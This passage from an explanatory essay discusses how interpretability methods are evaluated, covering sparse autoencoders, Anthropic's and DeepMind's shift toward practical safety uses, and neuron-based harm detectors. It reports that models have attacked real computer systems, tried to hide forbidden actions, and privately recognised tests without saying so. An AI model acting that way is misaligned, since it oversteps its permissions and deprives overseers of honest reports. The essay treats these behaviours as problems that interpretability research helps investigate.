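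A method can fall short of these standards and still be useful. Lee and colleagues mention Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders for computer code. Strengthening the patterns related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on problems that needed them. Yet sparse autoencoders reproduced models badly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the activity at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that he guessed they could still be useful.

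### Anthropic's change of priorities

Two large laboratories have since moved towards judging interpretability by its uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey described a similar change in Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

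Lindsey's reasons concern what people can no longer learn from a model's outputs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These purposes don't require a complete account of the network. An investigator might need to know only whether the model recognised that an action was forbidden.

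One of Anthropic's tools resembles the 2023 procedure for neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The training rewards close reconstruction, which is again a form of agreement. It doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, and the two trained models could in principle give words meanings that only they share. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

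### A wrong network and a partial tool

Suppose someone trains a network to find the largest of four numbers, but it always returns the second-largest, and researchers work out exactly how. The network is right only when the largest number appears more than once, which happens on about 3 per cent of inputs. By contrast, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, built a real tool that explains very little of its network. They picked out individual neurons that respond to harmful text. These generally detected such text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and using them does not require understanding the rest of the network.

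| Test | Exact account of the wrong network | Neuron that detects harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron simulation score | passes | passes if the description predicts the neuron's activity |
| Guaranteed accuracy of the network | fails, at 3% or less | fails, because it guarantees nothing |
| Guarantee divided by true accuracy | passes if the proof is short and tight | fails |
| Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | passes | passes if the claim about the neuron holds up on new text |
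| Use in safety work | passes if it helps someone find or repair the fault | passes |

Gross and colleagues' compact-proof method works with any scoring rule, so researchers could also score the faulty network's outputs against the second-largest number instead of the largest. They might then prove that the network gives the second-largest number almost every time. Someone trying to repair the network would find that proof more useful than a guarantee of 3 per cent accuracy.
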